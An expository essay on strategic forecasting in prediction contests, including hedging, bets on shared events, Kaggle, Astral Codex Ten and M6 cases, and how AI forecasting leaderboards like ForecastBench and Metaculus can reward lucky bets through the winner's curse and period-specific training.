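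This depends on the honest rivals all making the same forecast. If they disagreed, the team would have to place its entries outside the range of their forecasts or in the gaps between them. It also depends on the rivals having only one entry each or not thinking of the same plan. If all ten teams submitted opposite pairs of equal quality, each team would again have a 10 percent chance of winning, and none of the twenty forecasts would reflect what anyone believed.

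Some contests let each participant submit more than one entry. Kaggle's annual contest on the March Madness college basketball tournament, for example, allows up to two models per participant, according to Witkowski and colleagues.

### Why a leader hedges

So far, competition has mostly pushed entrants' predictions away from the crowd's. But Monroe and colleagues show that a forecaster who knows much more than her rivals can gain by moving her prediction toward theirs.

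They start with a single event and two forecasters. The informed one knows which answer is more likely and that the less likely one has probability $p$. The uninformed one has no idea which is which. In equilibrium, the informed forecaster reports the likelier answer with certainty, and the uninformed one tosses a coin and reports either yes or no with certainty. Half the time they give the same report and tie. The other half, the informed forecaster wins if the likelier answer comes true. Her chance of winning is therefore

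$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac34 - \tfrac{p}{2},$$

and her rival's is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{p}{2}$. With $p=0.2$, that is 65 percent against 35. If both had been honest, reporting 0.8 and 0.5 for the likelier answer, the informed forecaster would have won 80 percent of the time. Her ignorant rival gains a lot by gambling.

Monroe and colleagues explain in the extended version of the paper why neither forecaster can improve on this. If the informed forecaster moderates her report, she wins at most half the time, and if the uninformed one moderates his, he wins only when the unlikely answer comes true. So with one event, even the better forecaster exaggerates. With two events, the equilibrium is more complicated, and for $p$ between 1/3 and 1/2 the informed forecaster sometimes reports 0.5 on both.

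The benefit of hedging is clearer in longer contests. Suppose a contest covers 100 independent events, each with one answer that has a probability of 0.6. The leader knows which answer that is, while her rivals know nothing and report 0.5. The winner is whoever's forecast is closest to the share of events in which the likelier answer comes true, so a leader who honestly reports 0.6 wins if that share is above 55 percent. Against one rival, her chance of winning is about 85 percent. If she reports 0.55 instead, the share only has to exceed 52.5 percent, and her chance rises to 94 percent. She still wins every contest she would have won by reporting 0.6, as well as some she would have lost.

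Monroe and colleagues prove more generally that if every entrant reports nearly honestly, the leader does strictly better by reporting the midpoint between her belief and her rivals'. This holds when her advantage in knowledge is large enough and the contest is long enough. Such a contest therefore has no nearly honest equilibrium, even if more events are added. The paper compares the leader to a basketball team that runs down the clock near the end of a game, because she accepts a lower expected score to reduce her risk of a bad one.

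The theorem covers only whether she gains, and in a long contest the gain can be tiny. With 1,000 events instead of 100, the honest leader in the example wins more than 99.9 percent of the time. Hedging to 0.55 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to her chance of winning and still worsens her average score by 0.0025. Under the mixed utility described above, with $S$ as her average score, she would hedge in the 100-event contest if $w$ were above about 0.03, but in the 1,000-event contest $w$ would have to be nearly 0.8. In a long enough contest, a leader who cared even moderately about accuracy would not hedge.

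Monroe and colleagues also identify conditions under which two forecasters will be nearly honest. Each must be uncertain enough about the other's reports that the final gap between their scores could vary widely, and the score difference on any one event can't have too lumpy a distribution. Each must also think the contest is close, with very roughly a 20 to 80 percent chance of winning. Then a slightly better score on any one event raises the chance of winning by a nearly proportional amount, so a forecaster who wants to win will try to maximize her expected score, which under a proper scoring rule means reporting what she believes. Their bound on how far a report can be from the forecaster's belief shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes sixteen times as many events.

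These conditions conflict, because adding events tightens the bound but also widens the gap between a better forecaster and a worse one until the contest is no longer close. The proof also covers only two entrants. With more, each has to beat the best score among all the others, which is usually higher than any one rival's expected score. Monroe and colleagues expect this to bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Srinivasan and colleagues read the result as good news only for contests with a few skilled experts.

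### Hedging against a bet on a shared cause

Monroe and colleagues assume that the events are independent. A shared cause gives weaker forecasters a chance of winning that doesn't shrink as the contest gets longer, and it changes what the leader has to hedge against.

Suppose the leader in the coin model knows details of each question that are unrelated to the hidden coin, and this knowledge improves her average Brier score by 0.02. Her rival knows none of them. If the questions were independent, his chance of winning would fall toward zero as the number of questions grew. With the hidden coin, he can report 2/3 on every question. When the coin lands in his favor, this improves his expected Brier score by 1/36, or about 0.028 per question, which is more than the 0.02 the leader gains from her knowledge. Given enough questions, he beats an honest leader about half the time.

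The leader can respond by making the same bet as her rival and adjusting it with what she knows about each question. The coin then helps or hurts both of them equally, so her better knowledge decides the contest. This is hedging, because she has moved closer to her rival's forecasts to protect her lead, but someone who saw only her entry would probably call it an overconfident bet on heads.

She can't do this if a second rival has bet on tails. If she stays in the middle, one of the two will beat her however the coin lands. If she copies the heads bettor, she loses to the tails bettor when the coin lands tails. Choosing a side still wins about half the time, so the best forecaster now has a reason to gamble on the coin too. With a second entry, she could cover both sides and win nearly every time. She could also win with an honest forecast if her knowledge of the individual questions were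 worth clearly more than 0.028 per question, because neither bet could gain her rivals that much.

Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, with enough independent events, the ordinary rule that the highest score wins will usually select the best forecaster in some equilibrium, even though forecasters report dishonestly. But in this example, where the events are linked, the best forecaster wins only about half the time against two committed rivals, however many questions the organizers add.

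### Honesty in the long run

Monroe and colleagues quote Aldous's remark that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'" as an example of the folklore they set out to disprove. In context, the remark is about expected scores, and it is correct about those, whether there is one question or a thousand. Later in his paper, Aldous acknowledges that the optimal strategy isn't truthful for players who only want to win.

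The stronger claim, that enough questions also make honesty the best way to win, is partly true. By one rule of thumb, about twenty questions make winning by extreme forecasts very unlikely. Suppose twenty independent questions are all toss-ups and the other entrants forecast 0.5 on each. An entrant who guesses every answer and reports 0 or 1 needs at least sixteen correct guesses to beat them on the Brier score, which has a 0.6 percent chance of happening. The rule of thumb therefore works for wild guessing.

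It doesn't work for small misreports, since an entrant who always says 0.51 still wins 41 percent of the time with twenty questions. The organizers may not mind, because a forecast of 0.51 is nearly as useful as 0.5. A leader's hedging is a more serious exception, because her reports can stay far from her beliefs. But in a long contest with independent questions, she will probably win anyway, so she has little to gain from misreporting.

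The rule of thumb fails even for wild guessing if the questions share a cause. Suppose each of the twenty questions will resolve yes with probability 0.95 if the Republican wins and 0.05 if the Democrat does, and the election is a toss-up. An entrant who guesses the winner and reports 0 or 1 on every question accordingly beats the honest crowd about half the time. She would do just as well with 2,000 such questions. Organizers therefore can't tell much from the number of questions about whether honesty is a good way to win, unless they also know how strongly the answers depend on one another.

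### Averaging the forecasts

Organizers sometimes want the forecasts themselves more than a winner, and they often average the forecasts to get a single prediction. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) found in *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* that strategic forecasts can be better than honest ones for this purpose.

In one model of a forecasting contest, each entrant predicts a quantity after receiving a shared signal and a private one, and the closest prediction wins. Competition leads entrants to exaggerate their private signals. When the private signals are strongly correlated, entrants also randomize their forecasts. In both cases, the average of the strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of the same entrants' honest forecasts.

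The growth example helps explain why. Suppose the public estimate is 2 percent, the true figure is 4 percent, and thousands of private signals average out to 4. Each honest forecaster gives half the weight to the public estimate, which is right for someone with only one private signal. The average of their forecasts is 3 percent, which still gives the public estimate half the weight even though thousands of signals together are far more reliable. With the contest weights, the average is 3.24 percent, which is closer to the truth because the entrants gave the public estimate less weight.

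Witkowski and colleagues reply that a simple average isn't the best way to combine forecasts. More advanced methods, such as pushing the average further toward 0 or 1, consistently do better in practice and can make use of honest reports. In the growth example, an organizer who knew that everyone had given half the weight to the public estimate could recover the true figure exactly by doubling the honest average's distance from 2. Strategic forecasts would then have no advantage. She could also recover the figure from strategic forecasts, but only if she knew everyone's strategy.

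The benefit also depends on what the entrants exaggerate. In the model, they exaggerate private information that an average of honest forecasts underuses. Entrants who bet on an uncertain election may have no private information about it. In the earlier example, twenty entrants split 14 to 6 on an election that the Republican has a 70 percent chance of winning. If the 14 who bet on the Republican answer the student loan question with the conditional probability 0.8, and the other 6 answer with 0.3, their average is 0.65. That is the marginal probability, which a calibrated forecaster would have submitted. But the average is right only because the entrants happened to split in line with the odds. If they had all backed the favorite, it would have been 0.8.

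## What contestants have done to win

Several contestants have explained publicly how they gave up some accuracy for a better chance of a top place. One of them wrote a program to work out the best way to do it.

### Kaggle's basketball contests

Every March, Kaggle runs a contest on the American college basketball tournament, in which one loss eliminates a team. In the usual format, entrants give a probability for every possible pairing before the tournament starts, but only the 63 games that are played count toward the score. Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organization Battelle, won in 2017 (Ohio State University, *Andrew Landgraf (Statistics PhD '15) Wins 1st Place Prize*, 2017). He beat more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. That year's contest used the log score and gave prizes to the top five.

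Landgraf searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five:

1. He built a statistical model of the games. Because nobody knew exactly how strong the teams were, the model produced many plausible sets of win probabilities.
2. He built a second model of what his rivals would submit, using entries from the 2015 contest.
3. He simulated the tournament and the rivals' entries 10,000 times, which gave him 10,000 imaginary leaderboards.
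4. He repeatedly drew two sets of win probabilities from the first model, since he was allowed two entries, and counted how often the pair earned a top-five place. He chose the pair that did so most often.

An honest entrant would have submitted the average of all the plausible sets. Landgraf estimated that this would have given him a 15 percent chance of finishing in the top five, compared with 25 percent for the pair he chose.

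The average is like the calibrated forecaster, because it accounts for the full range of strengths the teams might have. A single draw is closer to the committed forecaster, because it treats one guess about those strengths as correct. If that guess rates a team higher than most people do, the team's predicted chances rise in every game it might play. But each bet affects only a few questions, because even the champion plays six games.

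Both percentages come from Landgraf's own models. They compare one honest entry with two strategic ones, so some of the gain may come from having a second entry. He checked his model of the rivals and found that it had predicted too few good entries in 2017 but had correctly predicted the score needed for fifth place, which mattered most for his purpose. An average competitor had about a 1 percent chance of a top-five place, so even Landgraf's honest entry would have been very strong.

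He entered again in 2018, when only the top three shared the $50,000 in prize money. This time he estimated his chance of winning a prize at about 4 percent. He told Battelle that luck plays a big role in these contests and that the goal is to "maximize that luck."

Other contestants gambled without simulating anything. Arfa and Femiano (2015), in *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit*, advise entrants to "gamble more" by changing the predictions for a few games by hand. They came 79th of 341 teams that year and write that most of the teams at the top and bottom of the rankings gambled this way. They don't explain how they know, but gambling would produce that pattern.

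A single game can affect an entry's ranking. Michael Lopez and Gregory Matthews won the $15,000 prize in 2014 with an average penalty of 0.530 under the log score, where lower is better. Their second entry, at 0.541, would have come fourth among 433 entries. Changing one toss-up game from 0.5 to 0.95 would have improved an entry's average by 0.010 if the guess was right, nearly the difference between first and fourth, and worsened it by 0.037 if it was wrong. Ehrenberg reports in *NCAA tournament puts prediction strategies to the test* that Lopez also advises people in ordinary office pools to find out which teams their rivals are picking and choose the opposite, and to take more risks in bigger pools.

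Kaggle has since changed the format. In 2024, entrants predicted winners instead of giving probabilities. They could submit up to 100,000 brackets, each a full set of predicted winners, and received the average of the brackets' scores. A mix of brackets can't have a better expected score than the best bracket in it, so entrants who wanted the best expected score had no reason to express uncertainty.

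By 2026, contestants were again submitting probabilities, now judged by the Brier score across the men's and women's tournaments combined. In *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, LaRock (2026) describes coming 21st out of 3,485 entries with a combination of five models. He argues that lowering the chances of strong favorites by hand, as he was once tempted to do because he knew from experience that upsets happen, always makes the Brier score worse on average. This follows from the score being proper if the model's probabilities are correct, but it doesn't tell an entrant how to finish first. Changing a toss-up from 0.5 to 1 would improve the average over the 126 games by 0.002 or worsen it by 0.006. An entrant who gambles can recover from that loss, but not from the same mistake under the log score. Still, LaRock's result shows that an entrant can reach the top 1 percent of a large field without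 gambling.

### The Astral Codex Ten contests

The clearest account of a bet on a shared latent event comes from a contest Scott Alexander ran on his blog for 2022. The 508 contestants gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine and whether the Dow Jones would end the year above 35,000. Alexander asked them to spend no more than five minutes on each question. He promised the winner "eternal glory" and gave prizes for the top five places. Astral Codex Ten (2023) reports that the winner, Amazon data scientist Ryan Kupyn, had a log score penalty of 25.68, compared with 40.21 for someone who answered 50 percent to every question.

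Kupyn told Alexander that he had designed his answers to maximize his chance of winning, using roughly this rule:

$$\text{chance of winning} \approx \frac{\text{chance that the predictions are accurate}}{\text{density of rivals with similar predictions}}.$$

This is essentially the ratio that Ottaviani and Sørensen derived for contests with very many entrants. Kupyn applied it to Ukraine. He thought that other people were underestimating the chance of an invasion, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices, including cryptocurrencies. So he gave higher probabilities on those questions than he would have if he had considered each one in isolation. He wanted a high-variance result because "last place was no worse than second." He thinks his predictions would have been much worse than the average entrant's if Russia had not invaded.

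Part of the difference between Kupyn's answers and the crowd's was honest disagreement. Suppose high inflation has a probability of 0.8 if Russia invades and 0.4 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks an invasion is 40 percent likely should answer 0.56, and someone who thinks it 60 percent likely should answer 0.64. Only an answer above 0.64 would show that the second person was betting on the invasion. Kupyn says he went further than his honest view, but he doesn't say by how much.

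Betting on the invasion was not the only way to get a high score. Skerry, who tied for third place, had expected less change than most people did and thought that this worked out well. By his count, the war, the Supreme Court's abortion ruling and the upheaval at Twitter accounted for at most three questions in total. He may have left out questions that the war affected indirectly, but his count suggests that much of the contest had little to do with Kupyn's bet. He also credits luck, including a conversation about the Philippine election a few days before he entered.

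Zach Stein-Perlman, a forecaster at the research group AI Impacts, came eighth. He entered under a pseudonym several sentences long, saying in it that he was being overconfident on purpose. The entry form told contestants that they had no strategic reason to give anything but their honest predictions. Stein-Perlman called this "totally false," because he cared only about his chance of doing very well, not his expected score. He said he would have been honest if Alexander had asked him to be, and he offered to let the organizers exclude him from their analysis.

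The organizers later found that they had judged a few questions incorrectly. The corrections didn't affect first or second place, but they changed third to fifth and moved a few people who had been very confident on those questions up or down by dozens of places. Even with 71 questions, a few confident answers can greatly affect an entrant's rank.

For 2023, Alexander ran the contest again with fifty questions. After he released the early entries, one commenter at Astral Codex Ten calculated that if the questions were all independent coin flips, a strategic entrant should gamble on roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of players, or about a dozen questions for 3,000 players. Under the Brier score, an entrant who gives certain answers on twelve coin flips and says 0.5 on the rest beats one who says 0.5 throughout only about 2 percent of the time, and gets all twelve right once in 4,096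 attempts. But if a single event decided all twelve answers, one correct guess about that event would make them all right. Another commenter had noticed the incentive to be overconfident and deliberately ignored it.

The 2023 contest also gives some evidence about how much the 2022 leaders owed to luck. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that five of the fifteen top scorers from 2022 entered again. On average they placed in the 88th percentile, or about 395th of the roughly 3,300 people in the main version of the contest, in which entrants couldn't see anyone else's forecasts. If the 2022 results had been pure luck, the five would have averaged about the 50th percentile. Alexander concludes that most winners are around the 90th percentile in skill and that luck brings them the rest of the way to the top.

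Five people who chose to return are a small sample, and Alexander doesn't say whether Kupyn or Stein-Perlman was among them. But Ezra Karger's results in two contests do point to lasting skill. Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, came seventh in 2022. In 2023 he entered a version that allowed unlimited research, and only four entrants across both versions finished ahead of him. He started from prediction markets and the superforecasters' answers, then adjusted them where he strongly disagreed. He didn't mention trying to stand out from his rivals.

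### What distortion gains in simulations

Simulations can directly compare a forecaster's chances with honest and distorted forecasts, a comparison missing from contestants' accounts. In the five-question tournament that Sempere and Lawsen simulated, the best distortion of two forecasts changed only their spreads and raised a perfect forecaster's chance of a top-three place from 13.5 to 17.3 percent. Changing both the center and the spread of a single forecast raised it to 16.2 percent.

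The gain from distorting one forecast is much larger than the random error in 5,000 simulated tournaments. The difference between distorting one forecast and two is small enough to be due to chance. Both figures are the best of many settings that Sempere and Lawsen tried, so they probably overstate the strategy's benefit slightly.

The benefit of distorting a single forecast mostly fades after about ten questions, but some forecasters still gained by distorting several in a larger simulation with 100 entrants and 30 questions. Skilled but imperfect forecasters who made their forecasts too narrow on five questions reached the top five about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for a perfect forecaster.

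All these questions were independent, so the benefit of a bet on a shared cause need not fade in the same way.

Sempere and Lawsen also found a forecaster in the top 1 percent on the platform CSET-Foretell who admitted to chasing points. The question was whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. A yes would bring a lot of points soon, while a no would probably take years to confirm, and by then the forecaster wouldn't care about the score. This incentive came from the timing of the answer rather than a prize for rank, but it likewise led a skilled person to report something other than their true probability.

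### Betting against the market in M6

In the M6 competition, which combined forecasting with investing, the shared cause was the movement of the financial markets. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports total prize money of $300,000, including $42,000 for each quarter. In the investment part, 163 teams chose portfolios from 100 stocks and funds over a year and could change their portfolios every four weeks. They could bet on prices rising (long positions) or falling (short positions). A team's score was its total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns, so taking larger positions alone didn't help.

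In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) asks how a team that can't predict prices could improve its chance of winning. About 75 percent of the teams' positions were long, so most teams gained or lost together when the market moved. A team with mostly short positions would do well when its rivals did badly. Staněk calls such portfolios adversarial because a team chooses them based on its leaderboard rank.

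He worked backward from the final month to find the best strategy. The team starts with mostly short positions so that its results differ from its rivals'. If it takes the lead, it switches to long positions, which makes its results more like its rivals' and harder for them to overtake. If it falls far behind or time is running out, it takes more short positions again. The teams could have worked out a similar strategy at the time from long-run market averages and the public leaderboard.

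Staněk tested the strategy in simulated competitions against 162 teams that chose their positions at random, with slightly more long than short.

| Portfolio | Average score | Chance of first place | Chance of top twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, like the rivals' | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal long positions in everything | 6.37 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Some real ability to predict returns | 11.76 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
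| Strategy for finishing first | −6.78 | 1.9% | 12.6% |

The strategy had by far the worst average score but won about three times as often as a random portfolio. It even won slightly more often than a team that could partly predict returns. It also had a much greater chance of finishing near the bottom. Equal long positions had a good average score but hardly any chance of finishing first.

When Staněk used resampled market returns and the real teams' portfolios instead, the strategy won 5.9 percent of the time. This is less convincing evidence of a trade-off, because the strategy also had a better average score than its rivals in this test. Some of its success came from betting against the market during the competition, when returns were below their long-run average.

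The actual results fit the same pattern. Teams with a smaller share of long positions than the median took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year. Such teams were also common at the bottom. Staněk argues that falling prices don't explain this, because the pattern held in every quarter. But an equally weighted long portfolio clearly did well only in the fourth quarter, when the one exception also occurred. So the competition had only one good test of whether short positions helped in a rising market.

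These portfolios don't show why the teams chose them. A team that expected prices to fall would also have taken short positions. Staněk tested the teams' scores for differences in underlying ability and found no evidence of any (p = 0.926). One year may be too short to detect real differences among 163 teams, but the winners' scores were no more extreme than random portfolios could produce. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) also compared the teams with random portfolios. Only random portfolios that mixed long and short positions could match the competitors' extreme results while limiting extreme losses.

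Professional investors seem to respond to similar incentives. Brown and colleagues (1996), whom Staněk cites, found that when fund managers' pay depended on relative performance, those behind at midyear tended to take more risk in the second half of the year than the leaders did.

### From intent to cause

Landgraf, Kupyn and Stein-Perlman all said they were trying to place well and not just to be accurate, and there is little reason to doubt them. Measuring how far they departed from their honest forecasts is harder, because it requires a record of both the honest forecasts and the submitted ones. Landgraf came closest to having one, since his model produced the average he would otherwise have submitted. Kupyn described the direction of his changes but not their size, and Stein-Perlman said only that his expected score was slightly worse.

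None of these accounts reports how the winner's honest forecasts would have placed on the same questions against the same rivals, so none shows that the strategy caused the win. Kupyn's bet probably helped him, because Russia did invade, but he might have won with his honest probabilities too. Landgraf's figures of 15 and 25 percent describe his chances before the tournament, and his win is consistent with either.

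There is also no count of the people who tried the same thing and failed. Alexander asked the 2022 winners for their methods, and few people who finish far down the leaderboard publish theirs. Contestants who gamble should be common near both ends of a leaderboard, so their presence near the top doesn't show how often gambling works.

Organizers could get better evidence by asking entrants what they would have forecast if only their expected score had mattered. They could ask after the deadline but before the outcomes are known, then score both sets of forecasts. Some entrants might refuse or lie, but Stein-Perlman volunteered that he was being overconfident.

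## How AI leaderboards can reward such bets without anyone intending them

An AI system can top a leaderboard with the same kind of bet that Kupyn made on Ukraine, even if its developer never thought of betting. This can happen whenever many systems lean different ways on an undecided event and someone picks out the best score afterwards. Paleka and colleagues describe the result as a winner's curse, in which the top score among many is partly luck and so overstates the system's skill.

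### Picking the luckiest lean

In a contest on the hidden coin's 100 linked flips, 21 systems each always forecast the same probability of heads, ranging from 0.40 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01. None is designed to win. The system closest to the share of heads gets the best Brier score, so the one at 0.60 wins if at least 60 flips land heads, and the one at 0.40 wins if at most 40 do. One of these two finishes first about 93 percent of the time. The calibrated system at 0.50 wins about once in 4,500 contests.

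The winner's average Brier score will be about 0.23, against 0.25 for the calibrated system. Over many contests, each with a new toss of the hidden coin, the winner would average 0.26. Its leaderboard score is therefore about 0.03 better than its long-run average, and anyone choosing by rank would choose the worse system.

Developers make the same kind of selection in private. They try many prompts, or many checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), test each one on past questions (a backtest) and keep the best. In a Metaculus survey after its spring 2026 tournament, bot makers recommended such testing to one another. Suppose one event decides much of the backtest, and each variant is independently equally likely to lean either way on it. With five variants, at least one leans the right way 97 percent of the time, and with ten, 99.9 percent. The developer keeps that variant and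 concludes that it forecasts better.

A longer backtest reduces ordinary selection luck but not this kind. The table below shows by how much the best of ten equally good variants beats its expected Brier score when every variant's forecasts are 0.1 away from a true probability of 0.5.

| The variants' errors | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down at random on each question | 0.015 | 0.005 |
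| Each variant always errs in one direction, and the questions share a hidden coin | 0.033 | 0.033 |

Keeping the best variant also selects for skill, so the developer will choose well if the variants differ enough in skill. But in the second row, a calibrated variant would beat the variant that leaned the right way only if knowledge of the individual questions improved its score by more than 0.023 per question.

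The public sees only the variant that the developer entered, so a leaderboard with 100 systems may result from several thousand private trials. The same problem affects research on what makes a bot good. Metaculus tested whether 33 features of the bots in its survey were linked to performance. Four were significant at the usual threshold, but none were after correcting for the number of tests.

### When contestants share a direction

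In Aldous's simulated tournament, the most accurate of 300 contestants never won. His model had ten questions at each true probability from 0.05 to 0.95, in steps of 0.1. But when only two people competed, a perfect forecaster won 87 percent of simulations against someone whose typical error was 0.1, and 99 percent against someone whose typical error was 0.2.

A perfect forecaster's chance of winning depends on how many rivals she has. If she had an independent 87 percent chance of beating each of a hundred rivals, she would beat them all less than once in a million contests. The chances aren't really independent, because everybody faces the same outcomes, but each additional rival still makes her less likely to win.

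In the main simulation, each contestant's errors were too high or too low at random on each question. Aldous also tried a version closer to a field of AI systems with fixed leanings, in which half of the contestants always overestimated the probabilities and the other half always underestimated them. One of the most accurate contestants now tended to win when the outcomes were balanced, meaning that events with a given probability happened about as often as that probability implies. When the outcomes were unbalanced, some of the biased contestants did better.

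Aldous's events are independent, so large imbalances are rare. On his 100 questions, the number of yes answers typically falls within about four of the expected 50. A shared event that moved every probability up or down by 0.05 would shift the expected number by five. With 1,000 questions of the same kind, ordinary variation would be about 13 and the shift would be 50. A shared cause therefore makes the large imbalances that favor biased contestants normal, especially in longer tournaments.

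Tournaments can still identify skilled forecasters. The Good Judgment Project put its top performers into elite teams each year, and Aldous quotes its researchers' finding that these people stayed highly accurate for two more years, across hundreds of questions. Someone who had merely guessed one year's big event would probably not have stayed accurate for that long. Aldous still thinks the method's assumption that a good result is strong evidence of ability deserves scrutiny.

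### Training on one period

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to forecast. The model makes a forecast, a program computes a reward from the outcome, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is a proper score, training doesn't favor bets aimed at finishing first. The data still causes a problem, because a thousand questions from one period may contain only one outcome of the event that links them.

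Suppose the training set consists of 1,000 flips that share one hidden coin, and Z = 1. Always predicting 2/3 gives the best average score, so training pushes the model toward 2/3. If the developer tests the model on held-out flips from the same period, it will seem to have improved, with a Brier score of about 0.22 instead of 0.25. In a later period, when the hidden coin is tossed again, its expected score is 0.28. If the training questions came from many periods, the best-scoring prediction would move back toward 0.5.

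A model trained on questions from 2025 would similarly learn what tends to happen under a Trump presidency. Some of this knowledge is legitimate, since a system forecasting events in 2026 should know who is president. But if the developer then backtests the model as if it were forecasting in September 2024, its forecasts will look remarkably accurate.

Paleka and colleagues describe a more direct leak. A model trained on the question of who will win an election has learned something about who will win the primaries. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the model has then always been trained on news up to the previous question, so it is only trained to predict a short way ahead. They would like a way to penalize memorization during training, but they don't offer one.

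One way to avoid this is to leave outcomes out of the reward. Chai, Liao and colleagues argue in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) that outcomes can't be used to distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guesses. They examined 150 attempts by AI agents at 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Agents that made identifiable errors, such as overstating their evidence or changing a probability without good reason, predicted the outcome correctly about as often as agents that didn't.

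They therefore trained a 35-billion-parameter model with a different reward. Another language model graded each step of its research on its choice of searches, treatment of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record of earlier work. Made-up facts and other serious faults received a fixed penalty. The grader never saw the outcome, so this stage of training couldn't directly reward a correct guess about the period's big event. It could still reinforce a leaning that the model and the grader shared.

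On 229 resolved ForecastBench questions, the trained model had the best Brier score of the agents tested, at 0.151, compared with 0.184 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also came first on 126 Polymarket questions from six days around the start of September 2026. The other agents' rankings differed considerably between the two sets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was second on the Polymarket questions but last on the ForecastBench ones, behind even the small model that Chai and colleagues had started from. Differences in subject matter, luck or a shared event could each explain these changes in rank.

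### ForecastBench

How a lucky bet on a shared cause affects a real leaderboard depends on where the questions come from, when they resolve and how the organizers turn scores into ranks. ForecastBench and Metaculus's main bot tournament differ in most of these ways.

| | ForecastBench tournament leaderboard | Metaculus seasonal bot tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 every two weeks | 300 to 500 over about four months |
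| Time to answer | 24 hours for the whole set | 1.5 hours for each question |
| Score | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | Log score relative to the other entrants |
| Ranking | Average of two equally weighted halves | Sum over all questions |
| Entries | Some teams have several | One prize-eligible bot per user |

In the original ForecastBench set that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and many asked whether violence would increase in a particular region. Each round now has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. The market questions come from four forecasting platforms. A program generates the dataset questions from ACLED, two collections of economic and other statistics, Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance. Each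 half counts equally toward the overall score, so ACLED questions can't dominate it.

The questions' outcomes are still clearly linked. Every forecast in a round is due on the same day, and share prices tend to rise and fall together after that. A dataset question can also ask for up to eight forecasts for different dates, and a price that jumps in the first week may well still be high in the fourth. Repeated rounds reduce the effect of these links by spreading the questions over many months of news, and there had been 33 rounds by August 2026.

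Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it takes the entry's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data. An entrant who matched the market price would get zero, and a negative result means the entrant beat it.

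This makes easy and hard rounds comparable, but it still rewards a bet on a shared event. If the market gives 0.5 on each linked flip in the coin model, its score is always 0.25. The heads bettor scores about 0.22 when Z = 1, and so appears to beat the market by 0.028.

Real margins on the leaderboard are smaller than that. Dominus calculates that, as of August 11, 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast had beaten the market price by 0.0173 and the leading AI entry, from Cassi AI, had beaten it by 0.0220. The superforecasters' figure comes from 57 resolved market questions, which they answered in a single round in July 2024. Across those questions, their advantage adds up to about one Brier point. Just six linked questions could produce about the same advantage if the market priced each at 0.5, a single event made each 90 percent likely to go one way, and an entrant bet correctly on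 that event. Nothing suggests that the superforecasters did this.

The leaderboard also has many entrants. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price that ForecastBench shows to forecasters, which is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better.

Without the correction, Cassi's entry and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out earlier. That is a fair argument for the superforecasters, whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited before anyone knew the outcomes. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out in July because it already led this leaderboard. The August data presumably include many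 of the results that had given it the lead.

### Metaculus, FutureX and other contests

Metaculus opens its tournament questions one at a time, whereas a ForecastBench entrant answers 500 questions on the same day. If an important event is settled in February, every Metaculus bot can know about it when answering the March questions, so a bet on the event affects only the questions that closed earlier.

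Metaculus also gives some questions special weights to counteract possible correlations between their answers. In spring 2026 the weights hardly affected the ranking on questions reserved for bots. Without them, the top ten would have been the same bots, with eighth and tenth place swapped. Either few of the questions were strongly correlated or the leading bots handled the correlations similarly. Weights also help only with correlations that somebody has noticed, and an election or a market crash can affect questions on very different subjects.

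Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows each user only one bot that can win prizes. A team therefore can't win a prize by openly entering one bot on each side of an event, but the rule can't prevent developers from trying many versions before choosing one to enter.

To guard against the winner's curse, Metaculus chooses the ten best bots on one set of questions and compares them with its professional forecasters on another set. A bot that was merely lucky on the first set should do worse on the second. The choice of questions can matter a lot. Cassi's bot missed the top ten on the questions used for selection but came fourth among the bots on the 99 questions that the professionals also answered.

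But both sets come from the same season. In the coin model, a developer could choose the best bot on 100 flips and test it on 100 new ones. If a heads bettor won the first round, it would nearly always beat the calibrated forecaster in the second, because Z would be the same. Testing on new questions removes luck specific to the old ones, but the luck of having guessed the shared event remains until the bot is tested on questions from a new period.

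Metaculus reports confidence intervals alongside the ranks. The top ten bots in the spring had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, and their intervals were about 8.5 points wide, so the organizers concluded that none of the ten was clearly better than the others. They drew a similar conclusion about the 65 bots they ran themselves, which used the same basic prompt with different language models or search tools. GPT-5.1 came first, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2, but the margin was too small to show which was better.

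Shorter contests leave more room for luck. In MiniBench, another Metaculus series, bots answer about 60 automatically generated questions in two weeks. The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete directly, has about 50 questions per season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot called laertes leading the summer Cup on August 20, 2026. In the spring bot tournament, laertes had finished outside the top ten. The bot may have improved, but with so few questions, its lead could also be luck.

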